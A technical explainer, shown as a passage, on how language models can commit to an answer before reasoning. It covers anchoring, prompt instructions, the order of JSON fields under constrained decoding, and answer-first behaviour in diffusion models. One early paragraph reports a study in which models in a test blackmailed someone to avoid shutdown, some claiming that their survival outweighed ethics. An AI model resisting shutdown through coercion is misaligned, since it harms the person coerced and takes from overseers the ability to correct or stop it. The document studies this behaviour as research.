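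Jo then used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. Its answer was also "walk" in five of the six runs that ended with "drive", which suggests that the reasoning sometimes overcame the initial leaning. This is one question with a small sample, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

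Macar and colleagues studied a test in which models could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Some models gave as a reason that their own survival mattered more than ethics. When the researchers regenerated the reasoning until no such sentence remained, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence.

### Telling the model to weigh the evidence first

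Developers often respond to these problems by adding an instruction to the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested two such instructions with GPT-4.1. One was to analyse the material step by step against each criterion before scoring, and the other was to disregard any earlier scores. In one test, the model scored a summary from 0 to 5, sometimes after seeing an earlier score that the researchers had set at 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. In another, it classified 219 business messages, sometimes after seeing a wrong label.

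| Test | Added instruction | No earlier verdict shown | Earlier verdict shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Average score | Analyse first | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Average score | Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| Correct labels | None | 76.3% | 68.5% | −7.8 points |
| Correct labels | Analyse first | 68.0% | 62.6% | −5.5 points |
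| Correct labels | Disregard earlier scores | 74.4% | 74.4% | 0 points |

The instruction to analyse first did not protect the model from the earlier answer's influence in either test. In the scoring test, the gap widened because the instruction raised the score given without an earlier verdict but did not change the biased score. On the messages, accuracy fell slightly less, but the difference was well within the margin of error, and accuracy was lower overall. The warning removed the average loss of accuracy on the messages, although 7 of 163 correct classifications still changed to the planted label. It did not reduce the effect on scores. The scoring test used only one summary, so its results could differ for other material.

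Warning a model about the source of a hint also helps only partly. Guo and colleagues measured the effect of a hint in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the suggested answer. In Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, a hint described as a dog's opinion raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average, enough to raise an answer's probability from 25% to about 71%. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average rise was 0.44, enough to go from 25% to about 34%. A sensible reader would ignore such a hint or count it against the answer. Larger models may handle the warning better, since these two are very small.

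The pattern is similar for anchoring, the influence of a number the model has already seen. In the price negotiations in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), telling a buyer model about the seller's anchoring tactic reduced the buyer's losses but did not eliminate them. Asking models to restate the anchor before answering reduced its effect on all five questions in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), but five questions were too few for a statistically significant result. Giving the models more room to reason did not help.

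An instruction to resist the user can also make a model less willing to accept good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models and two smaller ones suggested answers, each attributed to either the user or a reliable source. Half of the suggestions corrected a mistake. System prompts that warned only against deferring to the user also made the models less likely to follow the reliable source, and among the frontier models the drop in following the user and the drop in following the source had a correlation of 0.87. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), a similar instruction made DeepSeek and Doubao express uncertainty on about a fifth of the questions they had otherwise answered correctly, when they answered without reasoning.

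In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models debate questions and added a remark that favoured "yes" or "no". They measured the remark's influence as S = log₁₀(P(yes | nudged to yes) / P(yes | nudged to no)), so a score of 1 means that the model is ten times as likely to say "yes" when nudged towards "yes" as when nudged towards "no". Telling models not to let the user's premise influence the answer reduced S in some models and increased it in others. The largest improvement came from specifying the steps as well as the goal.

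Bhalla and Gligorić then gave the models ten worked examples that followed a fixed sequence of steps. The model had to identify what the user was suggesting, answer under the opposite suggestion, answer from general knowledge, answer while ignoring the user, and then give its final answer. This brought S close to zero for most of the models. For Claude Opus 4.6, S fell from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user's remarks were worded most confidently. They also report that the models still responded to genuine evidence.

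The experiment doesn't show which part of the longer prompt made the difference, because that prompt added both examples and written steps to the instruction. With the instruction alone, the models had to answer in a single word. The longer prompt also overcorrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to answer against confident remarks and did so more strongly after working through the steps.

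## Output formats that put the reasoning field before the answer field

A developer who wants the reasoning before the answer can make the model fill in a form. The usual form is JSON, a way of writing data as named fields, and a schema describes which fields the output must contain. The insurer could use this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": { "type": "string" },
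    "answer": { "type": "string", "enum": ["pay in full", "refuse"] }
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "answer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Or it could use this one:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "answer": { "type": "string", "enum": ["pay in full", "refuse"] },
    "reasoning": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "answer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
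}
```

The two schemas differ only in the order of their two field definitions. Each requires both fields, accepts any text as the reasoning and allows only two answers. But the answer can depend on the written reasoning only under the first schema.

The JSON standard defines an object as an unordered collection of fields, so a program that checks finished output against a schema will normally accept the reasoning and answer fields in either order. To guarantee the order, software has to control the output while the model is generating it.

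### Masking one token at a time

Constrained decoding translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted text. At each step, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule as:

p_GCD(x_t | x_<t, G) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) · 1[x_t valid under G]

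Here x_t is the next token, x_<t is the text so far, G is the grammar and p is the model's own probability. The last factor is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. The ∝ sign means the software rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose the insurer uses the first schema. The probabilities below are invented, and each word or phrase counts as one token to keep the example short.

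| Text so far | Model's own probabilities | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `{"` | answer 70%, reasoning 20%, others 10% | reasoning 100% |
| `{"reasoning": "` | The 40%, Pay 25%, others 35% | almost unchanged |
| `… "answer": "` | pay 60%, refuse 40% | unchanged |
| `… "answer": "pay` | in part 90%, in full 10% | in full 100% |

In the first row, the model would probably have started with the answer if the mask hadn't prevented it. In the second row, the mask has almost no effect because the reasoning field accepts any text. The model could still give its answer first by starting its reasoning with "Pay this claim because".

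The last two rows show a side effect of masking. The model most likely would have written "pay in part", but by the time the mask blocks "in part", the model has already written "pay" and can only continue with "in full". Masking therefore produces full payment 60% of the time. Suppose the software instead let the model write complete answers and discarded those that broke the format. The model would write "pay in full" in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of cases and "refuse" in 40%, so full payment would make up only 13% of the remaining answers. Lee and colleagues describe masking as myopic for this reason. Several research groups have developed methods to approximate the second distribution, because sampling from it exactly is intractable.

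### Whether providers keep the order

Developers who use a hosted model depend on its provider to apply the grammar. According to OpenAI's documentation, the output follows the order of the keys in the schema. One of its examples, a mathematics tutor, lists the steps before the final answer. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but no particular schema, so it does not fix the order of the keys.

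Anthropic also keeps the schema's order, except that it puts required fields before optional ones. If the insurer required "answer" but left "reasoning" optional, the answer would come first even if the schema listed it second.

Google's Gemini service used to sort fields alphabetically by default, according to earlier documentation that a developer quotes in the forum post *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*. "Answer" comes before "reasoning" in the alphabet, so both of the insurer's schemas would have produced the answer first. In *Output order in structured outputs*, another developer noticed that Gemini filled in "primary_categories" before "reasoning", and that renaming "reasoning" to "explanation" moved that field to the front. Alphabetical sorting would explain both observations. According to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini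 API*, the service now preserves the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

Developers have reported problems with OpenAI's service too. *Key Ordering Issue in OpenAI Structured Outputs* reports that the output ignored the schema's order even in strict mode. In *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, a developer found that the model followed the schema but suspected that OpenAI's web page for testing prompts sometimes reordered the schema when saving it. These are individual, unconfirmed reports, but developers who rely on the order have good reason to check it in the raw text as it arrives.

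A provider that keeps the fields in order does not guarantee a complete output. Anthropic warns that the output may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its token limit. When the reasoning field comes first, a response that runs out of tokens may contain no answer.

Anthropic also warns that a field asking for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning can trigger a refusal. It recommends asking for a short explanation and leaving the reasoning to thinking blocks, which come before the response. A field for brief notes on each of the four documents would follow this advice more closely than a field for the model's full reasoning.

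### How much accuracy the format costs

Early research suggested that strict formats make models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) tested JSON, XML and YAML, and according to *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), it found larger losses with stricter formats. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) cites the same work for one cause, that a model may give its answer before its reasoning. If that were the only cause, placing the reasoning field first would solve the problem.

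Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics problems fell even though their XML, Markdown and LaTeX grammars all put the reasoning before the answer. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using those three formats and JSON. They ran the same prompts with and without constrained decoding to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over the tasks and formats.

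| Model | Accuracy in free text | Change when asked for a format | Change when the decoder also enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
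| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models are open-weight, and the other four are available only through their providers. The open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Asking for the format therefore accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Lee and colleagues conclude that better decoding methods can recover only a small part of the loss.

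That holds on average, but the decoder mattered more in some cases. On mathematics in JSON, enforcement lowered the scores of Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 8B and SmolLM3 by another 6 to 11 points beyond the loss from the request. Developers also cannot easily enforce a format without requesting it in the prompt. Anthropic's service automatically adds a description of the format to the prompt, and Lee and colleagues excluded the combination of a constraint with no format description because it produced incoherent text.

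They suggest that requesting a format harms accuracy by changing how much the model writes. About 71% of the formatted responses were shorter than the same model's free-text response to the same question. Right answers became wrong most often, in over 40% of cases, where the format had shortened or lengthened the response the most. But the models answered each question only once per condition, with random sampling, so some answers would have changed even if the format had not. An unusual length may also result from a failed attempt rather than cause it.

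Most of the accuracy loss remained when the models were given examples or a description of the schema. Two other remedies recovered most of it. The first uses one call to generate an answer in free text and a second call to convert it to the required format. This raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over a single formatted response and significantly lowered it in only 2 of 72 comparisons, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. The second has the model generate its reasoning in a separate channel before it writes the formatted output. This raised accuracy more, by an average of 9.2 points, but significantly lowered it in 11 of the 72 comparisons.

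Some of the gain from the second call is hard to attribute to better reasoning. On the science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 7 points higher with two calls than in free text. Reformatting a wrong answer cannot make it correct, so the second call probably changed some answers or put them in a form that the scoring program could read more reliably.

The three newest closed models did no worse on average when the prompt requested a format without enforcing it. GPT-5.4 nano's large loss under enforcement came from formats other than JSON and was worst on mathematics in XML, at 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Its output had the right fields in the right order but did not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the model mainly on JSON.

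### Puzzles on which the reasoning field helped

A required reasoning field sometimes raised accuracy on the logic puzzles, which involve using clues to match attributes to people or things. When asked for a format, GPT-5.4 nano gained 7 to 14 points, depending on the format, and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 1 to 12. For each model, Lee and colleagues read 100 cases in which only the formatted response was correct. The free-text failures were mostly reasoning errors, so the gain did not come mainly from easier answer extraction.

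Nemotron's gain in JSON is more relevant to the problem of early commitment. In free text, the model tended to start with a solution table and fill it in before working through the clues, and an early wrong entry led to further errors. The JSON format made it write its reasoning in a separate field first, and accuracy rose by 8 points.

The form mainly kept Olmo 3.1 32B from answering without any reasoning. In free text, 16% of its responses to the puzzles were guesses with no working. When Lee and colleagues excluded such responses, three of the model's four gains on the puzzles disappeared or became losses. A required reasoning field therefore seems most useful for a model that would otherwise skip the reasoning or put it after the answer. It helps less if a model already reasons in free text, and the format may still reduce that model's accuracy.

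### Formats that leave no room to reason

Fan tested a more severe restriction. Function calling is another name for tool calling, in which the model writes the arguments of an operation for a program to run. A developer can leave the model to decide whether to call the function, or can force it to. Fan gave GPT-4o-mini 100 of the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics and compared four ways of answering:

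| Required output | Correct | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no enforced schema | 51% | 436 |
| Long JSON schema described in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

When forced to call the function, the model wrote only the arguments. These were 328 tokens long, so they evidently contained more than a number, but Fan argues that the model had to compress its reasoning to fit it into them. When the model could choose whether to call the function, it did so in 8 of 100 cases and solved 57% of the problems. When it could reason in one round and submit its answer through the function in the next, it solved 59%. The loss therefore came from having no chance to reason before the call, rather than from function calling itself.

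In another experiment, Fan varied the number of fields in the schema. The shortest schema had only an answer field. The next added one reasoning field, and the longest had separate fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, verified steps and the final answer. Fan described these schemas in the prompt but did not enforce them with a decoder.

| Model | Free text | Answer only | One reasoning field | Long schema |
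|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 36.3% |

Adding one reasoning field raised GPT-4o's score from 17% to 59%. The other models did well even with an answer field alone, possibly because they were free to write out their working before the JSON. The longest schema also asked for the steps before the answer, but it lowered the scores of three of the four models, so a schema can be too demanding even when it puts reasoning first.

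Fan attributes the losses to models having little spare capacity on problems near the limit of their ability, so that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field order competes with the mathematics. Most of Haiku's loss, however, came from a 2,048-token limit, which cut off 49% of its responses to the long schema. Raising the limit to 8,192 increased its accuracy from 52.5% to 84%, compared with 88.7% in free text. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it barely helped, so Fan's explanation is more plausible for that model.

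This also explains why Haiku's performance did not drop in Lee and colleagues' tests, which used simple schemas and a limit of 8,192 tokens. That setup is close to Fan's condition with one reasoning field.

The long schema did less harm when the models reasoned in free text first and then converted the result to JSON within the same response. Haiku's score rose from 54% to 82%, which recovered 80% of its loss, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37% to 57%, which recovered 87%. GPT-4o did slightly better this way than in ordinary free text, perhaps because the two-phase prompt gave it more guidance.

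Fan doubts that the strongest closed models avoid these losses and suggests that most tests are too easy to reveal them. On 133 problems from past AIME competitions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Sonnet's 93% with the long schema is also uncertain, because two later runs gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider ran the model.

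### Building free text into the grammar

CRANE (2025), by Banerjee and colleagues, adds rules to a restrictive grammar so that the model can reason freely within otherwise constrained output. According to Fan, this preserved the model's reasoning while keeping the output correct in form.

Banerjee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for such rules. Lee and colleagues report that Banerjee's group proved that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is. If the grammar allows only "pay in full" or "refuse", the model has to finish nearly all its computation before the first token. A free-text field lets it write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps.

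The "reasoning" string in the insurer's first schema is a simple rule of this kind. But the model still writes that text inside JSON, so it has to escape line breaks and quotation marks. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen et al., 2025) avoids this by letting the model write freely until a trigger switches on constrained decoding.

Canoğlu and Qara used reasoning fields throughout a system for logical inference. The model had to write a list of proof steps and then say whether a statement was true, false or uncertain. Each step and the verdict started with a free-text reasoning field. The verdicts were 0.4 to 1.4 points more accurate than those from ordinary chain of thought on three of the four benchmarks, and within 0.1 points on the other. Only 34 of 4,085 responses needed a second attempt because of errors in the form. These results suggest that even a complicated form need not reduce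 accuracy, though the comparison was with free text, not with the same fields in reverse order.

### When other instructions reverse the order

Other instructions can override a reasoning template that exists only in the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) returned to the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Jo prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a template for describing the situation, task, action and result. With this template in a prompt of about ten lines, the model gave the right answer, "drive", in all 100 runs of a follow-up test. Jo then put the same template in an interview-coaching product's prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines and included the instruction "Lead with specifics". The model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

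Jo's explanation is that the added instructions made the model state its conclusion first. In a separate manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, stated that the car had to be there and then recommended driving. A program that reads only the first line would have recorded the wrong answer.

The example does not explain the main result very well. In the condition with no correct answers, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model did not just reach the right conclusion too late. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which left little room for a four-part analysis. Jo did not test these instructions separately.

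An enforced schema would have kept "Walk" out of the answer field until the reasoning field was complete, but the model could still have started the reasoning field with "Short answer: Walk" and written everything after that with the conclusion already in its context.

### A task on which answering first did better

Putting the reasoning before the answer is not always better. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, gave models a photograph from the Arab world with one statement that matched it and two that were culturally plausible but did not match. On 500 such items, they compared a prompt that asked for reasoning first with one that asked for the answer on the first line and the justification after it.

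Answering before reasoning, rather than after, reduced the error rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model from 9.2% to 5.0%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 14.2% to 8.2%. The smaller model made fewer errors answering first than the larger one did reasoning first. Of the 39 answers that changed for the larger model, 29 went from wrong to right, 8 from right to wrong, and 2 from one wrong answer to another.

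Part of the advantage could have come from responses that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Hoque and Hossain checked this with InternVL2, another family of models. In its 8-billion-parameter version, 3.2% of the responses that reasoned first contained no answer, but excluding them lowered the error rate only from 9.8% to 9.3%. They suggest that writing about a plausible but false statement makes the model more likely to choose it, but this remains a hypothesis because they did not test whether the written reasoning was faithful.

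The models could see the whole picture before writing anything, and the task required them to recognise things rather than calculate. An explanation adds little to such a task and may mislead the model. In mathematics problems, by contrast, the model often has no answer until it has written out some of the steps. In the insurer's case, reading the plumber's report is close to recognition, but applying the exclusion to the months of corrosion takes at least one further step. A test on past claims would be a better guide to the right order than either set of benchmark results. Hoque and Hossain also set the order only through the prompt, and their models were small, so a larger model with an enforced schema might behave differently.

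### What the field order guarantees

If the provider keeps the schema's field order and the response is complete, the reasoning field comes before the answer. This order determines where the reasoning appears, but not what it says or how it affects the answer.

An empty string satisfies the insurer's first schema, and Anthropic's service does not support a minimum length for text fields. Some of the company's software libraries check the length after the model finishes, but a long field can also be worthless, as GPT-5.4 nano's placeholders suggest. Separate fields for the four documents would at least make a missing note easy to spot.

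A careful analysis in the reasoning field may also have little influence on the answer, since most answers stayed the same when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. The insurer could test for influence with another of their methods, replacing the reasoning in a completed form with a case for the opposite answer and having the model fill in the answer again. If the answer almost never changes, the reasoning has little effect on it. If it often changes, the model is using the reasoning, but it may still have settled on its original answer before writing anything. The test requires a model that lets developers write the beginning of the output themselves, which Anthropic's service does not allow with an enforced JSON format.

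## Diffusion models, which can fill in the answer before the reasoning

Putting the reasoning field first works because most language models write from left to right. Masked diffusion language models instead start with a response made entirely of blanks and can fill them in any order, so a model may settle the last line before it has written the first.

### Filling a blank canvas

In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the network to predict a randomly hidden share of the tokens in each text, with the size of that share also random, from the tokens left visible. To generate a response, the software starts with a canvas, a row of mask tokens whose length the developer chooses in advance. At each step, the network reads the prompt and the canvas and predicts every masked token at once. The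 software keeps some of these predictions and masks the rest again. In principle it should choose at random which to keep, but Nie and colleagues found it effective to keep the most probable ones, a rule called low-confidence remasking.

Suppose the insurer asks such a model for a reason followed by a recommendation. In this invented run, each word is one token:

| Step | Canvas |
|---|---|
| 0 | `____ ____ ____ ____ ____ ____` |
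| 1 | `____ ____ ____ ____ Recommendation: ____` |
| 2 | `____ ____ ____ ____ Recommendation: pay` |
| 3 | `____ pipe ____ ____ Recommendation: pay` |
| 4 | `____ pipe burst ____ Recommendation: pay` |
| 5 | `The pipe burst ____ Recommendation: pay` |
| 6 | `The pipe burst overnight. Recommendation: pay` |

The reason comes first in the finished text, but the model generated "pay" before the reason and then conditioned the reason on it, as a left-to-right model does when it answers first.

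Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, measured how early the right answer appeared among LLaDA's predictions on GSM8K, counting only problems that the model eventually solved. With low-confidence remasking, the answer had appeared by the halfway point for 24% of these problems. When they added the suffix "Answer:" to mark where the answer belonged, the figure rose to 76%. Both figures count the answer's first appearance, so the model could still have changed its prediction afterwards.

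### When an answer becomes permanent

In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom and colleagues use a stricter measure. They count a token as committed from the step at which it is unmasked for good. A response is answer-first if the answer commits before the median token of the reasoning that precedes it in the text. They use "backfill" for any reasoning token that commits after the answer. With diffusion models, the software can log the step at which each token commits, whereas researchers who study left-to-right models have to infer when an answer settles from forced answers or probes.

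On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, LLaDA-8B typically committed its answer 23% of the way through the steps and the median reasoning token at 50%. With a canvas of 512 positions, 74% of its responses were answer-first. The network may have run many times before it commits the answer, so an early answer is not necessarily a guess.

### Allowing commitments only near the left edge

Yeom and colleagues changed the order with a rule they call frontier gating. If f(t) is the left-most blank at step t, the software may commit a token at position i only if

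i < f(t) + 16.

When the left-most blank is at position 40, for example, the software can fill only positions 40 to 55. It cannot fill in an answer at position 300 until at most 15 blanks remain before it. The network still makes predictions for the whole canvas, and the prompt, the number of steps and the number of tokens committed at each step stay the same.

They developed their analysis on the first 250 GSM8K test questions and then applied it to the remaining 1,069. In both prompts below, they asked LLaDA-8B to finish with "The answer is" and a number.

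| Prompt | Accuracy, any order | Accuracy, gated | Answer-first responses, any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format only | 76.9% | 82.5% | 15.9% |
| Format plus "Let's think step by step" | 74.3% | 83.2% | 24.5% |

The instruction to think step by step made the model more often commit its answer before its reasoning, and increased the gate's benefit by 3.3 points (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.1). On MATH-500, the instruction had no clear effect on that benefit.

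With the format-only prompt, the gate corrected 60% of the wrong answers in answer-first responses and 16% of the other wrong answers. This is only a correlation, since the responses were not assigned to the two groups at random. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference, because harder questions produced more answer-first responses, and errors on harder questions would presumably be harder to correct.

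The gate has no effect on very short responses. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, the outputs were seven tokens long, which fit within the 16-position window, and all 250 were identical with and without the gate. The gate also did not measurably change accuracy on two sets of programming tasks, where the answer is the whole function rather than a few tokens at the end.

On MATH-500, the benefit depended on the length of the canvas:

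| Model | Canvas length | Backfill without the gate | Accuracy gain from the gate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 256 | 80% | 9.3 |
| LLaDA-8B | 512 | 77% | 8.1 |
| LLaDA-8B | 768 | 46% | 1.2 |
| LLaDA-8B | 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 256 | 84% | 13.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 512 | 80% | 6.9 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 1,024 | 6% | 4.9 |
| Dream-7B | 256 | 2% | 3.2 |
| Dream-7B | 512 | 2% | 2.4 |
| Dream-7B | 1,024 | 1% | 5.3 |

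On the shorter canvases, the LLaDA models used 15% to 22% of the space for reasoning before the answer and filled much of the rest with text that could no longer change the answer. The gate raised that share to about 95%. LLaDA-8B scored 29.6% with the gate on 256 positions and 27.5% without it on 512, so some of the gate's benefit may come from using limited space better rather than from the order itself. Varying the window from 1 to 128 positions changed when the model committed to its answer, but accuracy did not rise steadily with later answers.

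Dream-7B was the exception. Its developers converted it from a left-to-right model, and it usually reasoned before answering even without the gate. Its largest gain came on the longest canvas, where 54 ungated responses ran to the end and were all wrong. Without those responses, the gain fell to 1 point, which could be due to chance.

### Delaying only the answer

Frontier gating rearranges the whole response, so we cannot use it to test whether the timing of the answer alone matters. To test this, Yeom and colleagues converted 640 GSM8K questions to multiple choice with four options. Before generation began, they placed a fixed template in the canvas: the heading "Reasoning:", 280 blanks, the heading "Final answer:" and one blank for the letter. In one condition, the software could not fill the answer blank until step 140, about halfway through.

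Holding back any early token changes the network's input at later steps, which alone might improve accuracy, so the researchers added a comparison condition. For each question, they found a reasoning token that had originally committed at almost the same step as the answer, and blocked that token instead of the answer until step 140.

| Model | Accuracy with no delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
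|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Both delays used the same questions and form, blocked one position until the same step and gave the model no hint about the answer. The extra gain in the last column must therefore come from which position was delayed. A stronger disturbance does not explain it, because the reasoning delay changed more of the software's later choices. The answer may still matter because it is an unusually influential token rather than because it is the conclusion. Delaying other influential tokens would help separate these explanations, but Yeom and colleagues acknowledge they did not do this.

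Dream-7B gained far more than the LLaDA models, partly because it started much lower, which the researchers could not explain. On MATH-500, it committed its answer 42% of the way through without the form, but at about the second of 281 steps with it. LLaDA-8B also answered much earlier with the form, which fits the effect of the "Answer:" suffix in Li and colleagues' experiment.

Putting the reasoning field first in a JSON schema does not make a diffusion model fill it first, and reserving a field for the answer may lead the model to answer almost immediately. None of these experiments used JSON, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

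### Asking for the answer first

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when the prompt requires the answer before the reasoning. In this format, the left-to-right model Qwen2.5-7B solved about 23% of GSM8K problems. LLaDA-8B solved about 55%, nearly as many as when it gave its reasoning first. Dream-7B lost more accuracy than LLaDA but less than Qwen.

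The researchers attribute LLaDA's stability to low-confidence remasking. They built a test called ReasonOrderQA, in which the model must find numbers hidden in a long passage and combine them with a formula. On average, LLaDA completed its answer by step 10 of 256 for X + Y + Z, step 63 for (X + Y) × Z, and step 203 for (X − Y × Z) × W. The network was less confident about harder answers, so the software filled in other tokens first, and the reasoning could develop while the answer above it was still blank.

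They also tried other rules for choosing the next token, including one that made LLaDA fill its blanks strictly from left to right:

| Model and order of filling | Accuracy, reasoning printed first | Accuracy, answer printed first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, most confident token first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% |

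When the answer came first, LLaDA scored about 10 points higher filling in confident tokens first than working strictly left to right. But even with left-to-right order, it beat Qwen by almost 18 points, so most of its 28-point lead must have another cause. Yu and colleagues suggest that LLaDA benefits from predicting the whole canvas even when it fills in only the next position. Qwen was still by far the best model when it could reason first.

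Confidence is also an unreliable guide to the order for solving a problem. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, tested a base version of LLaDA on 200 long additions in which a carry had to pass through 28 columns. Filling in the digits the model was most confident about first produced a wrong sum in 8.5% of cases, while filling them in from right to left, as people do on paper, produced no wrong sums. The errors included digits just beyond the chain of carries, which the model filled in with confidence before it had computed whether a carry would reach them. The insurer's model could similarly be confident about "pay" because most claims for burst pipes succeed, and fill it in before the plumber's report has affected the text.

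### Whether the two studies conflict

Yu and colleagues changed the printed order of the reasoning and the answer, and compared diffusion models with a left-to-right model. Their results suggest that diffusion models reason before they answer. Yeom and colleagues kept the reasoning first in print but changed which blanks the decoder could fill, and their results suggest that the models often fill in the answer first. The measurements are compatible, because LLaDA can lose less than Qwen from an answer-first format and still do better when the decoder delays its answer.

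Low confidence delays hard answers, but on ordinary mathematics problems the delay is often too short for the reasoning to come first. In Yeom and colleagues' experiment, the share of answer-first responses rose from 36% on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 92% on the hardest. Yu and colleagues' own results on MATH-500 also cast doubt on the claim that the delay is long enough. LLaDA completed its answers at about step 49 on the easiest problems and step 72 on the hardest, so even the hardest answers were usually permanent within the first 30% of the 256 steps.

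### What a left-to-right rule costs

Frontier gating changed the time per step by less than 1.5%. But the main experiments committed about one token per step. The usual reason to choose a diffusion model is that it can commit many tokens at once, and a narrow window limits how many.

A fixed order might also affect how many different solutions a model can find. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) let LLaDA attempt each problem up to 1,024 times. On a set of programming tasks, it solved 21.3% of the problems only when it wrote from left to right, and 0.6% only when it could choose the order. On single attempts, free order was often as good or better. They also found that, in free order, the model tended to postpone words such as "Therefore" and "Since" until it had written the text after them. This is a small-scale form of rationalization, because the model chose the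 connecting word to fit a conclusion it had already written.

*Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (Jeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the lost variety to the remasking rule instead. Under that rule, the software draws a token for every blank and keeps only the most probable of these. Suppose there are m independent blanks, and each draws its most probable token with probability c. The software then keeps a different token only when no blank draws its most probable one, which has probability (1 − c)^m. With c = 0.1 and m = 128, this is about 1 in 700,000. Choosing the blank first and then drawing its token raises the chance to 90%. With that change, LLaDA solved about as many problems in free order as from left to right. The two rules are identical when the model always takes its most probable token, as it did in Yeom and colleagues' experiments, so the dispute does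 not affect their results.

### What the printed text can prove

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model that enforces order between blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases. The model starts each canvas from random tokens instead of masks and can revise any of them until the canvas is finished. The software then freezes that canvas and starts the next. Reasoning in one canvas is therefore always fixed before an answer in a later one, but within a single canvas the model may settle on the answer before the reasoning.

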